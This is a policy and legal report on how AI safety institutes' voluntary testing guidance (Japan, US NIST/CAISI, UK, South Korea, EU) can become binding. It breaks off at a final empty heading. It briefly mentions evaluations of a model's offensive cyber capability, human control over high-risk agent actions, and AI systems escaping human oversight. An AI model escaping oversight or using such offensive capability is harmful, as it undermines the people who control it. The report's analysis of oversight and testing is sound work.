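# The legal status of AI safety institutes' testing guidance and how it becomes binding

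## What the institutes publish and what makes a rule binding

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and publish advice on how others should test them. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on dangers such as help with cyber-attacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Their advice is voluntary almost everywhere, and an institute usually cannot act against a developer that ignores it. But the advice can gain legal force when a body with more power adopts it. A legislature may copy it into a statute, a ministry may make it a condition of a purchase, or a judge may consult it when deciding how careful a company should have been.

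### The institutes

The US government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, according to *US AI Safety Institute*, an entry in the EA Crux Project's online wiki. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. In June 2025 the department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SSTI, a US non-profit that follows technology policy, reported that the department had also changed the centre's priorities to make it industry's main government contact for testing.

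The centre has since changed its name again. By 12 October 2026, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST now writes "SI" where it used to write "AI", but the tasks listed on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follow those of 2025. In both versions, the centre helps industry develop "voluntary standards" and makes "voluntary agreements" with developers. Most of its documents and agreements still carry the 2025 name, CAISI, which remains the handier label for the office.

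Britain also opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, within its Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It tests models and publishes Inspect, an open-source evaluation program that institutes in other countries recommend. Japan followed in February 2024 with the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), which is part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency and has kept its name.

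These three belong to an international network formed in November 2024. Its other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

Institutes can test open-weight models without permission because anyone can download and run them. NIST announced that CAISI had evaluated one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. For pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its release, an institute without legal powers has to ask the developer for access because the developer holds the only copies.

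### A Japanese guide

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025) is version 1.10 of a document that J-AISI first published on 18 September 2024. Version 1.10 extended the guide to models that handle images as well as text. The current version, 1.20, dated 7 July 2026, adds AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence, often by operating other software. J-AISI's web page for the guide (2026) offers version 1.20 only in Japanese, so English readers still have version 1.10, on the cover of which J-AISI asks them to check the original for accuracy.

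The guide is mainly about systems that have a large language model as a component. J-AISI starts from six "key elements" of AI safety, which it took from the Japanese government's guidelines for businesses: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. From these and from foreign publications, several of them American, it derives ten perspectives for an evaluation:

- control of toxic output
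- prevention of misinformation, disinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk and unintended use
- privacy protection
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability

Under each perspective, J-AISI describes the state that a developer should aim for, gives examples of what could go wrong, and suggests questions for the evaluator. One question under toxic output concerns information that people could use for cyber-attacks, terrorism or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The evaluator feeds the system test data designed to elicit such information, then checks whether the system omits it or refuses to answer. Another question is whether the system's score on a numerical measure of toxicity shows any problems. J-AISI does not set a pass mark for either question.

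According to its summary, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), J-AISI collected more than 200 descriptions of risks from 34 publications on agents for version 1.20. It sorted them by their impact and by the part of the system they concerned. It then added autonomous behaviour and interaction with the outside environment as two perspectives that apply only to agents. A sample question is whether people can observe and control high-risk actions such as deleting files or gaining higher access rights. The main evaluators are the developer's or provider's own managers, though J-AISI also recommends outside experts. Evaluators should repeat the evaluation at appropriate times and within reasonable limits, both of which J-AISI leaves them to decide.

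J-AISI's guidance is worded as voluntary. It offers basic concepts that developers and providers "can refer to when conducting AI Safety evaluations". Its firmer passages usually use "should", as in "Readers should ensure". This is consistent with the convention in technical standards, where "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement. J-AISI also says that its perspectives "are not exhaustive", so a developer that has worked through all of them still cannot cite J-AISI as authority that it has tested enough.

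### An American guide

CAISI's nearest counterpart is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, a draft released on 30 January 2026 that has a narrower subject. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. In an automated evaluation, a computer does the scoring, often with the help of another language model. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, whether they develop models, deploy them or test them for others.

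NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, gives the purpose as the "voluntary adoption" of good practices and says CAISI expects to produce "additional voluntary guidelines" for other kinds of evaluation. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), submitted by researchers there, also describes the draft's contents as "voluntary practices". CAISI asked the public which of the draft's practices were already established and which were only emerging, so the draft is weak evidence of what evaluators ordinarily do.

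The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on AI 800-2 and refers to it throughout, so it gives a good idea of the practices involved. Under this guide, the evaluator first writes down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure. It then chooses benchmarks that suit that purpose and considers whether the questions may have appeared in the model's training data, which would inflate its score. Next, it writes a protocol that sets out which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score its answers. Three principles, guided by AI 800-2, shape the protocol: results should allow fair comparison between models, test conditions should resemble real use where practical, and costs should be proportionate.

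Much of the advice concerns capability elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can do. A model's score can understate its ability if the prompt suits it poorly or if it refuses the task. An evaluator may therefore have to change the prompts over several runs, and the network advises documenting each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A legal duty that only required companies to "test" a model would treat a company that tried a single careless prompt the same as one that spent weeks on testing, even though their results could be very different.

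AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The network linked to the January text in July 2026, and the recent announcements on NIST's news list in early December include a newer draft but no final version of AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced that newer draft, NIST SP 2400-801, on 24 November, and the public can comment on it until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model, compared with, say, an internet search. An older guide for developers, on the deliberate misuse of their models, had reached its second public draft by January 2025, according to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024). Anyone who wants to turn these documents into obligations has to work with texts that NIST is still changing.

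### Soft law and binding force

Guides like these are soft law, meaning published norms that are meant to guide conduct but that no court or agency can enforce as such. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) also uses this term. Its *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) says that Japan promotes AI safety "mainly" through soft law, "particularly through guidelines", and lists the institute's evaluation guide under guidelines, separately from the country's regulations.

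A norm has binding force when breaching it has a legal consequence, such as a fine, damages, a lost contract or an order. The words "as such" in the definition of soft law allow for indirect effects. A Japanese court cannot penalise a company simply for departing from J-AISI's guide, but it might use the guide to help decide another question, such as whether the company was careless.

Soft law can also change what companies do even when it has no legal consequences. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the Hiroshima Process code, and later added a voluntary questionnaire on how organisations apply it. J-AISI reports that 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies, had submitted answers for publication by March 2026. That is a meaningful response, but filling in a questionnaire is much less of a burden than delaying a product to test it.

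Whether a sentence binds anyone depends less on its wording than on the kind of document it stands in. Take this clause, which is made up for illustration and comes from no institute:

> Test the model for dangerous cyber capabilities before release and record the method.

The first half is close to J-AISI's question about cyber-attacks, with one difference. J-AISI's evaluator checks whether a system withholds dangerous information, while the made-up clause is about what the model is able to do. The second half resembles the network's advice on documentation. The same clause could appear in five kinds of document:

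| Where the clause appears | Who writes it | What follows if a developer skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Guide | A public body, such as an institute | Nothing, in itself |
| Technical standard | Experts from companies, governments and elsewhere, working through a standards body | Nothing, in itself, but the developer cannot honestly claim to meet the standard |
| Code of practice | Officials, companies and experts, in varying combinations | It depends on any statute behind the code, and often on whether the developer signed |
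| Regulation | A legislature, or an agency that a statute has empowered | Typically a fine or an order, whether or not the developer ever agreed to the rule |
| Contract term | The parties to the contract | Damages or loss of the contract, if the other party takes action |

Technical standards, like guides, are voluntary and contain technical advice. Unlike guides, they come out of a formal process in which the participants have to reach broad agreement, and they often contain requirements that an auditor can check one by one. One example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. NIST describes one aim of AI standards as agreement on "foundational concepts and terminology". Such agreement makes a standard easier for a lawmaker or a buyer to adopt than a guide whose terms are still changing.

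The title "code of practice" is a poor guide to a document's legal effect. No statute backs the Hiroshima code. Other codes explain how to meet a general duty that a statute imposes, and a company that departs from such a code may have to show that it met the duty in another way.

Precise wording also matters more once a guide's text becomes binding. A developer reading the made-up clause in a guide can decide for itself which cyber capabilities are "dangerous", whether a limited trial with a few customers counts as "release", and how much detail a record of the method needs. Once the clause is binding, a regulator, a judge or the other party to a contract can reject those decisions. Loose drafting that did no harm in a guide can then make the duty hard to enforce, or put a company in breach when it thought it had complied.

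### Four questions about each route

Any route by which guidance might become binding raises the same four questions:

1. Who turns the guidance into a duty?
2. Who owes the duty?
3. Who can enforce it?
4. What does a breach cost?

The institutes write for different readers. J-AISI addresses managers and executives at companies that develop or provide AI systems. The network wrote its guide for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test other people's models. If a government required developers to follow the network's guide, they would have a legal duty whose details were written for evaluators.

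Suppose a public hospital buys a chatbot and puts the made-up clause into the contract. The hospital has created the duty and the seller owes it, even if another company trained the underlying model and only that company could have tested it before release. The hospital can enforce the clause, and a seller that breaches it may have to pay damages or lose the contract. A patient harmed by the chatbot usually cannot sue on the clause, because generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If a legislature instead put the clause into a statute backed by fines, the company that developed the model could owe the duty directly. A regulator, rather than the hospital, would decide whether to act on a breach, and the patient could sue under the statute only if the legislature had provided for that.

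## Why the US centre at NIST can only advise

Congress has never given NIST the power to regulate AI developers. CAISI is an office within NIST, so it has no more authority over those developers than NIST does. NIST's authority comes mainly from two sections of Title 15 of the U.S. Code. Section 272 lists the agency's general functions, and section 278h-1, which Congress added on 1 January 2021 through the National AI Initiative Act, covers its work on AI.

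### What the statutes let NIST do

In section 272, Congress set NIST up as a "science, engineering, technology, and measurement laboratory" and gave it functions that mostly involve helping others. NIST is to "assist industry" with technology and measurement, "advise government and industry on scientific and technical problems", and cooperate with companies, states and other governments in establishing "voluntary consensus standards". It also develops methods for testing equipment and systems, which is broad enough to cover AI models.

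NIST may also make contracts, including cooperative research and development agreements, on whatever terms it considers appropriate. Section 278h-1 repeats this power for AI. CAISI therefore has a legal basis for agreements to test models before release, but developers can refuse to sign them.

Even the broadest wording in section 272 would be a weak basis for a power to regulate. It authorises the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to take "all actions necessary and appropriate" to accomplish the purposes of the NIST Act, but the functions listed after those words are about research, measurement and cooperation. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court said that Congress does not change the fundamentals of a regulatory scheme through vague terms or side provisions.

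Section 278h-1 requires NIST to advance standards, guidelines and methods for AI. It also allows NIST to set up testbeds and support work on "best practices and voluntary standards", including benchmarks and ways of auditing a system. CAISI's draft on benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, falls well within these provisions. Congress also required NIST to develop a "voluntary risk management framework" for AI, which NIST published in January 2023.

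Congress added that the framework must not "prescribe or otherwise require" the use of specific technology products or services. This restriction would stop NIST from using the framework to make companies buy a particular testing program, but it does not mention a general requirement to test. The framework is voluntary because Congress called it voluntary and did not require any company to follow it.

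### The powers NIST lacks

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for car safety, can set safety standards that carmakers have to meet, order them to hand over information, and seek penalties from those that do not comply. Neither section of the Code gives NIST any of these powers over AI developers.

Suppose CAISI published a final guide telling developers to test for dangerous cyber capabilities before release and to record the method. A developer that released its model untested would break no rule. If it ran the test but kept the record private, CAISI could ask for the record but not demand it. CAISI also could not fine the developer, delay the release or demand a copy of the model to run the test itself.

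NIST issues some regulations, such as the procedures for laboratories that choose to seek its accreditation, and some of its standards bind federal agencies and their contractors. But these do not give it general power over companies that develop AI. An executive order could not create that power, because authority over private companies has to come from a statute or the Constitution. A president can only direct how NIST uses the authority it already has.

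### An office without its own statute

No Act of Congress created CAISI. Slides from NIST (2025) attribute the change from AI Safety Institute to CAISI to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting under President Trump's direction. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agency likewise attributes the centre's role as industry's main contact to Lutnick's direction. FedScoop described the centre as lacking formal authorisation from Congress. Its latest name, CAISSI, is in line with an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told federal agencies to write "SI" instead of "AI". That order left existing legal definitions unchanged, as Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?*

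The Commerce Department created the centre by its own decision and can generally rename, redirect or close it in the same way. Congress has come closest to recognising the centre through its spending laws. It appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The money covers a limited period and does not guarantee that the centre will exist afterwards.

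NIST's wider AI programme has a firmer legal basis. Congress authorised specific sums for it in section 278h-1, but those authorisations ended with $93.7 million for fiscal 2025. NIST's duties under the section continue, and Congress can still appropriate money for them. If the department closed CAISI, NIST would still have to advance AI standards and guidelines, but it would not have to keep a centre that tests frontier models.

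The department hired a director for the centre in April and dismissed him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). By November the centre still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

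Some critics fear the new arrangement will let politics influence the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. No statute specific to the centre determines whom its staff report to or what they must publish.

### Bills that would give the centre a legal footing

Members of Congress put forward at least four proposals in 2026 to write the centre into law. Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell sponsored one (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act*, 2026), and Representative Ted Lieu sponsored another (BillTrack50, *American Leadership in AI Act*, 2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a much larger draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Obernolte also sponsored a bill about the centre alone, H.R. 9363 (PolicyRisk, *AI Security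 and Innovation Act*, 2026).

| Proposal | What it would do for the centre | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | Authorise it to promote voluntary standards | Reintroduced on 26 February 2026 |
| American Leadership in AI Act (House) | Establish it within NIST to develop standards and best practices | Introduced and sent to committee on 27 April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (House) | Authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027–2029 | Discussion draft dated 2 June 2026 |
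| AI Security and Innovation Act (House) | Authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027–2032 and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation | Approved by the House Science Committee on 25 June 2026 |

The committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act unanimously, and none of the four appears to have got further than that. Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call reported that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will take over the majority in that Congress, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026).

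The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the centre a more secure position but no power over developers. Under the 16 June draft, which predates the committee's vote, the centre would set up a process for "voluntary agreements" with developers and support the "voluntary adoption" of standards. A separate clause denies its director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority". The section establishing the centre would expire five years after enactment unless Congress renewed it.

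That draft also would not have settled the dispute about unpublished reports. It left publication to the director, who "may" release an evaluation if he or she thinks it appropriate. Information from a developer could become public only with the developer's consent.

The draft Great American AI Act would give the centre a regulatory role for the first time. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the act would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and reports on their models' risks. The centre would certify the independent organisations that audit whether those companies comply, so its direct power would be over auditors. FedScoop reported that the centre's own guidelines and standards would remain voluntary.

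### How US law separates rules from guidance

US administrative law distinguishes rules that have the force of law from guidance that does not. An agency can make a binding rule only if Congress has given it the authority, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988). The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally also requires a procedure known as notice and comment, in which the agency publishes its proposal, invites the public to comment, considers the comments and issues a final rule with an explanation of its basis and purpose.

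The Administrative Procedure Act exempts "interpretative rules" and "general statements of policy" from notice and comment. An interpretative rule explains how an agency understands the law, and a general statement of policy announces how it plans to use its discretion. Lawyers usually call both guidance. An agency cannot punish a company merely for departing from guidance, and has to show that the company broke a statute or a binding rule.

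CAISI's guides have even less legal weight than a regulator's guidance, which usually rests on a law the regulator can enforce. NIST has no AI safety law to enforce against developers, so a company that ignores AI 800-2 does not risk breaching an underlying duty to NIST. NIST invited public comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, as an agency might when making a rule, but an agency can consult the public on any document, and doing so does not give it authority that Congress has withheld.

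Agencies sometimes treat their guidance as if it were binding. A leading case is *Appalachian Power v. EPA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, DC decided in 2000. A binding Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule required air-pollution permits to include periodic monitoring where the underlying emission standard did not require any. In 1998 EPA issued guidance that went further and directed state officials to review, and if necessary strengthen, monitoring that the standards already required. Power companies and industry groups sued.

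EPA argued that the document was not final or binding, and pointed to a disclaimer at the end. The judges disagreed, writing of the rest of the text, "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates." They also considered how EPA used the document, reasoning that guidance is binding in practice if an agency bases enforcement on it, or leads companies or state officials to believe that permits will be invalid unless they comply with it. EPA had in effect changed its rule without notice and comment, so the court set aside the entire guidance.

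EPA could try again with the proper procedure because Congress had given it power to make rules about permits. NIST would not have that option. If CAISI ordered every developer to follow AI 800-2, the order would be invalid even after a full round of notice and comment. CAISI also could not enforce it, since it cannot refuse permits or impose fines. The case is more relevant to agencies that do have such powers. If one of them began to use a NIST guide as a compulsory checklist without making a rule, a developer could challenge that agency on the same grounds the power companies used.

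### Whether NIST should have more power

The Trump administration has defended the voluntary approach as a deliberate policy. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying of AI at an awards ceremony in May 2025, "We're not going to regulate it." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president also praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

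A practical argument for keeping NIST out of regulation is that a company has less reason to hide a worrying result from a body that cannot punish it. Good testing also depends on cooperation, because evaluators may need unusual access and help from engineers who know the model. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that its staff could see what the models were capable of. A company might well hesitate to give such a version to a regulator that could use the results against it.

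These figures show that voluntary testing can produce real access, but they do not prove that NIST's lack of power was the reason. Companies may also want the government's expertise on weapons and cyber-attacks, or hope that cooperation will make mandatory rules less likely.

Developers have limited legal protection for the information they share with CAISI. NIST cannot punish a developer, but other agencies can, and evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests. Section 272 addresses this problem for NIST's cybersecurity work on critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information that companies share with NIST for that work to regulate them. Section 278h-1, which covers AI, has no such protection. A developer has to rely on its agreement with CAISI and on general laws about confidential business information,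 which mainly limit disclosure. The AI Security and Innovation Act would extend a similar ban on regulatory use to information that developers give the centre.

Critics of the voluntary approach say it depends on the goodwill of the companies being tested. A developer can refuse to sign an agreement, or sign one and then not fix the problems evaluators find. NIST describes the improvements that follow from its agreements as "voluntary". Developers are less likely to take part if they have something to hide, so a good record among willing companies is weak evidence about the others.

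Outsiders also struggle to check how well the system works. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors the companies choose. That is an overstatement, since CAISI also evaluates models, but unpublished evaluations do not help the public much. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, nobody outside the process could judge whether a company was following it.

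The car regulator shows that one agency can both test products and regulate them. However, it can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the maker's help, and CAISI can't get an unreleased model that way. A power to demand access would solve that problem, but a reluctant company might do no more than the law required, leaving evaluators with a copy of the model and little help in finding out what it can do.

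Congress has already given NIST limited powers of compulsion in another field. The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center, lets NIST enter sites and subpoena evidence when it investigates a serious building failure. NIST can only make recommendations based on its findings, and cannot punish the builder or rewrite building codes. A similar law for AI could let CAISI demand access to a model while leaving any penalties to another agency. Unlike NIST's building investigators, who arrive after a failure, CAISI would need that access before the model is released.

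## Why the UK institute has no powers, and how other institutes compare

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has much the same legal status as CAISI. It is an office inside a government department, no Act of Parliament created it, and it can ask a developer for a model but cannot demand one. MPs from three parties set this out in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), writing that the institute is "not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models before release.

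### An office that ministers can create and move

The UK Government's founding policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, justified the institute mainly as a source of knowledge. It argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and that only governments could run some tests because they required secret national security information. Ministers also argued that governments had to understand the technology better before they could regulate it well. They intended the institute to inform later rules, which other bodies would make and enforce.

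On 22 July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) lists these changes among the prime minister's own decisions. The institute is now closer to the centre of government but gained no new authority over companies. A later prime minister could move or close it in the same way.

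In British law, a minister's power can come from an Act of Parliament, from the royal prerogative (what remains of the monarch's historic powers), or from the ordinary legal capacities that the Crown shares with private people. These ordinary capacities are enough for most of what the institute does, such as hiring scientists, running experiments, publishing results and signing agreements. In *New London College* (2013), a Supreme Court case about immigration guidance, Lord Sumption confirmed that the Crown does not need a statute to use its general administrative powers for the ordinary business of government.

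A private laboratory cannot make Google hand over an unreleased model, and neither can a minister who relies only on the legal capacities that a private laboratory has. The classic authority is *Entick v Carrington* (1765). The king's messengers had searched a writer's house and taken his papers on a minister's warrant, and the court held them liable for trespass because no law authorised the warrant. Officials who seized a model today without statutory authority would face the same objection.

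In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government planned to give the institute "binding regulatory functions". Baroness Lloyd replied by describing the institute's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" into serious risks from AI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

The institute's access therefore depends on negotiation. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a ministerial statement to Parliament on 12 October, reported weeks of talks with developers and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. The talks, held at a gathering of developers in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York, appear to have succeeded, since the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon by the date of the statement. But the word "retain" suggests that the government did not regard continued access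 as certain.

### What the institute achieved with Claude Mythos

UK AISI was able to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview without using any legal powers. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected organisations because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. UK AISI published its own results on 13 April.

The institute first gave Mythos Preview hacking exercises in which it had to break into a system to find hidden text. The model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level exercises. The institute then had it carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated the attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before in the institute's tests. The simulated network had no active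 defenders, so the evaluators could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company.

Within days, ministers drew on the institute's work in an open letter urging business leaders to improve their cyber defences. A formal demand for access, with time for the company to respond or appeal, might well have taken longer than the whole evaluation.

But Anthropic had already restricted the model before the institute published anything, so the episode is better evidence that the institute influenced public understanding than that it influenced a release. The institute would have had no results of its own if Anthropic had refused to share the model, and it could only have warned people if Anthropic had released the model to everyone against the institute's advice.

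Events in June showed how a government with legal powers can act. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a Lords exchange about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which had become unavailable worldwide. One peer's understanding was that the US government had found security flaws and used "the legislation that was available" to cut off access. CAISI has no power to do that, so the authority must have come from elsewhere in American law.

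### The promised frontier AI bill

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new Labour government was more tentative in the King's Speech later that month, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the parliamentary session. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers, but its list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

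In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that legislation in 2025 would make the developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public body with some independence from ministers. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants the institute to become a regulator, writes that the government also promised to give the institute a statutory footing when it responded to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a review of AI policy.

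A statutory footing is a smaller change than the campaigners want. An Act could protect the institute's existence, budget and independence while leaving developers free to refuse it access. To give the institute authority over developers, Parliament would have to impose a duty on them and a penalty for breaching it.

The government did not introduce the bill in 2025, and in 2026 ministers were still defending a different approach. On 4 June the Lords debated an AI Regulation Bill, but it was a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government support. The minister who replied emphasised Britain's part in international work on AI at the United Nations, the OECD and the Council of Europe, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). In July a minister told the Lords that the government would "legislate where we need to" but thought "context-specific regulation" was best, as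 Westminster Brief records. Under that approach, a medical regulator deals with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking. This suits finished products better than frontier models, which may be dangerous before anyone applies them to a particular use.

Britain still had no "legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance" when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026. The committee identified ten gaps, including no statutory powers to obtain models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment. Its suggestions included a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. A Commons committee can only make recommendations, and the government normally replies within two months.

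On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told another Commons committee that humans must remain in control of AI, and set out four principles. One of them, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, is independent verification, under which outside experts would check how developers manage risks and might work inside their laboratories. Burnham quoted a letter he had received from the institute the day before, warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. He credited the institute as one source of his intervention, which shows that it has considerable influence despite having no powers. The principles do not bind developers, and Burnham offered them as the start of an international conversation ahead of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

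### A late addition to the cyber bill

A narrower law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, may arrive sooner. It mainly concerns the computer systems behind essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government said it would explore using the bill to address AI systems that escape human oversight and the reporting of near misses.

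It tabled an amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's purpose is to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would set out the details later in regulations, after consulting industry.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly. She says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. The bill could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, say, an energy company used its model. Smith criticises the amendment, but her reading is compatible with the official purpose, because ministers often seek wide powers for a limited aim. Regulations of this kind could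 make the institute's testing methods compulsory for some developers, but only if ministers wrote those methods into them.

At an earlier stage of the bill, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had tried to have the institute itself named in the law. The House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) refers to a proposed clause headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". The government's version, as Smith describes it, instead gives the powers to the government in general.

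Smith also objects that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose early access to them if it regulates their makers. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its 7% must have other causes. The higher European figure is more relevant, but the EU's many other rules on data and digital services could explain the difference.

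The dependence is real, and even the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which favours legislation, acknowledged that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. A British power to demand models would work best against companies that wanted to keep selling in Britain, and those companies already have a reason to cooperate.

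### South Korea and the European Union

South Korea's institute has a basis in statute but no powers of compulsion. Article 12 of the AI Framework Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026, allows the science minister to operate an AI safety research institute and lists tasks such as analysing risks and developing ways to evaluate safety. The institute had already opened in November 2024, inside a government-funded research centre.

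The Korean ministry has the enforcement powers. Under Article 32, developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and report the results to the minister. If the ministry suspects certain breaches, Article 40 lets it demand documents and inspect the business, then order the business to stop or correct them.

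Article 43 sets a maximum fine of 30 million won, or about US$20,000. The ministry can fine a developer that skips its risk assessment only if the developer ignores an order to correct the failure. That order is likely to matter far more to a frontier developer than the fine. The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

The EU AI Office combines testing and enforcement. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, set up the office by its own decision in January 2024, as part of its own staff. Like UK AISI, the office began without a founding statute, but the EU's AI Act gave the Commission powers over developers of general-purpose models and required it to entrust the work to the office.

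Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand documents and other information from a developer to check whether it is complying. Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning the large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose. For either purpose, the Commission can require access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

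Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

| Institute | Legal basis | Who can compel a developer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Ministers' general powers | Nobody, under any law specific to frontier AI | None |
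| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Article 12 of the AI Framework Act | The science ministry | 30 million won |
| EU AI Office | A Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | The Commission, acting through the office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Even the EU does not require government testing before a model is released. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and following a code of practice is one way to show that they have done so properly. The AI Office can check their work and run its own tests, but only on one of the grounds in Article 92, and developers do not need its approval before putting a model on the market.

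## What testing agreements oblige governments and developers to do

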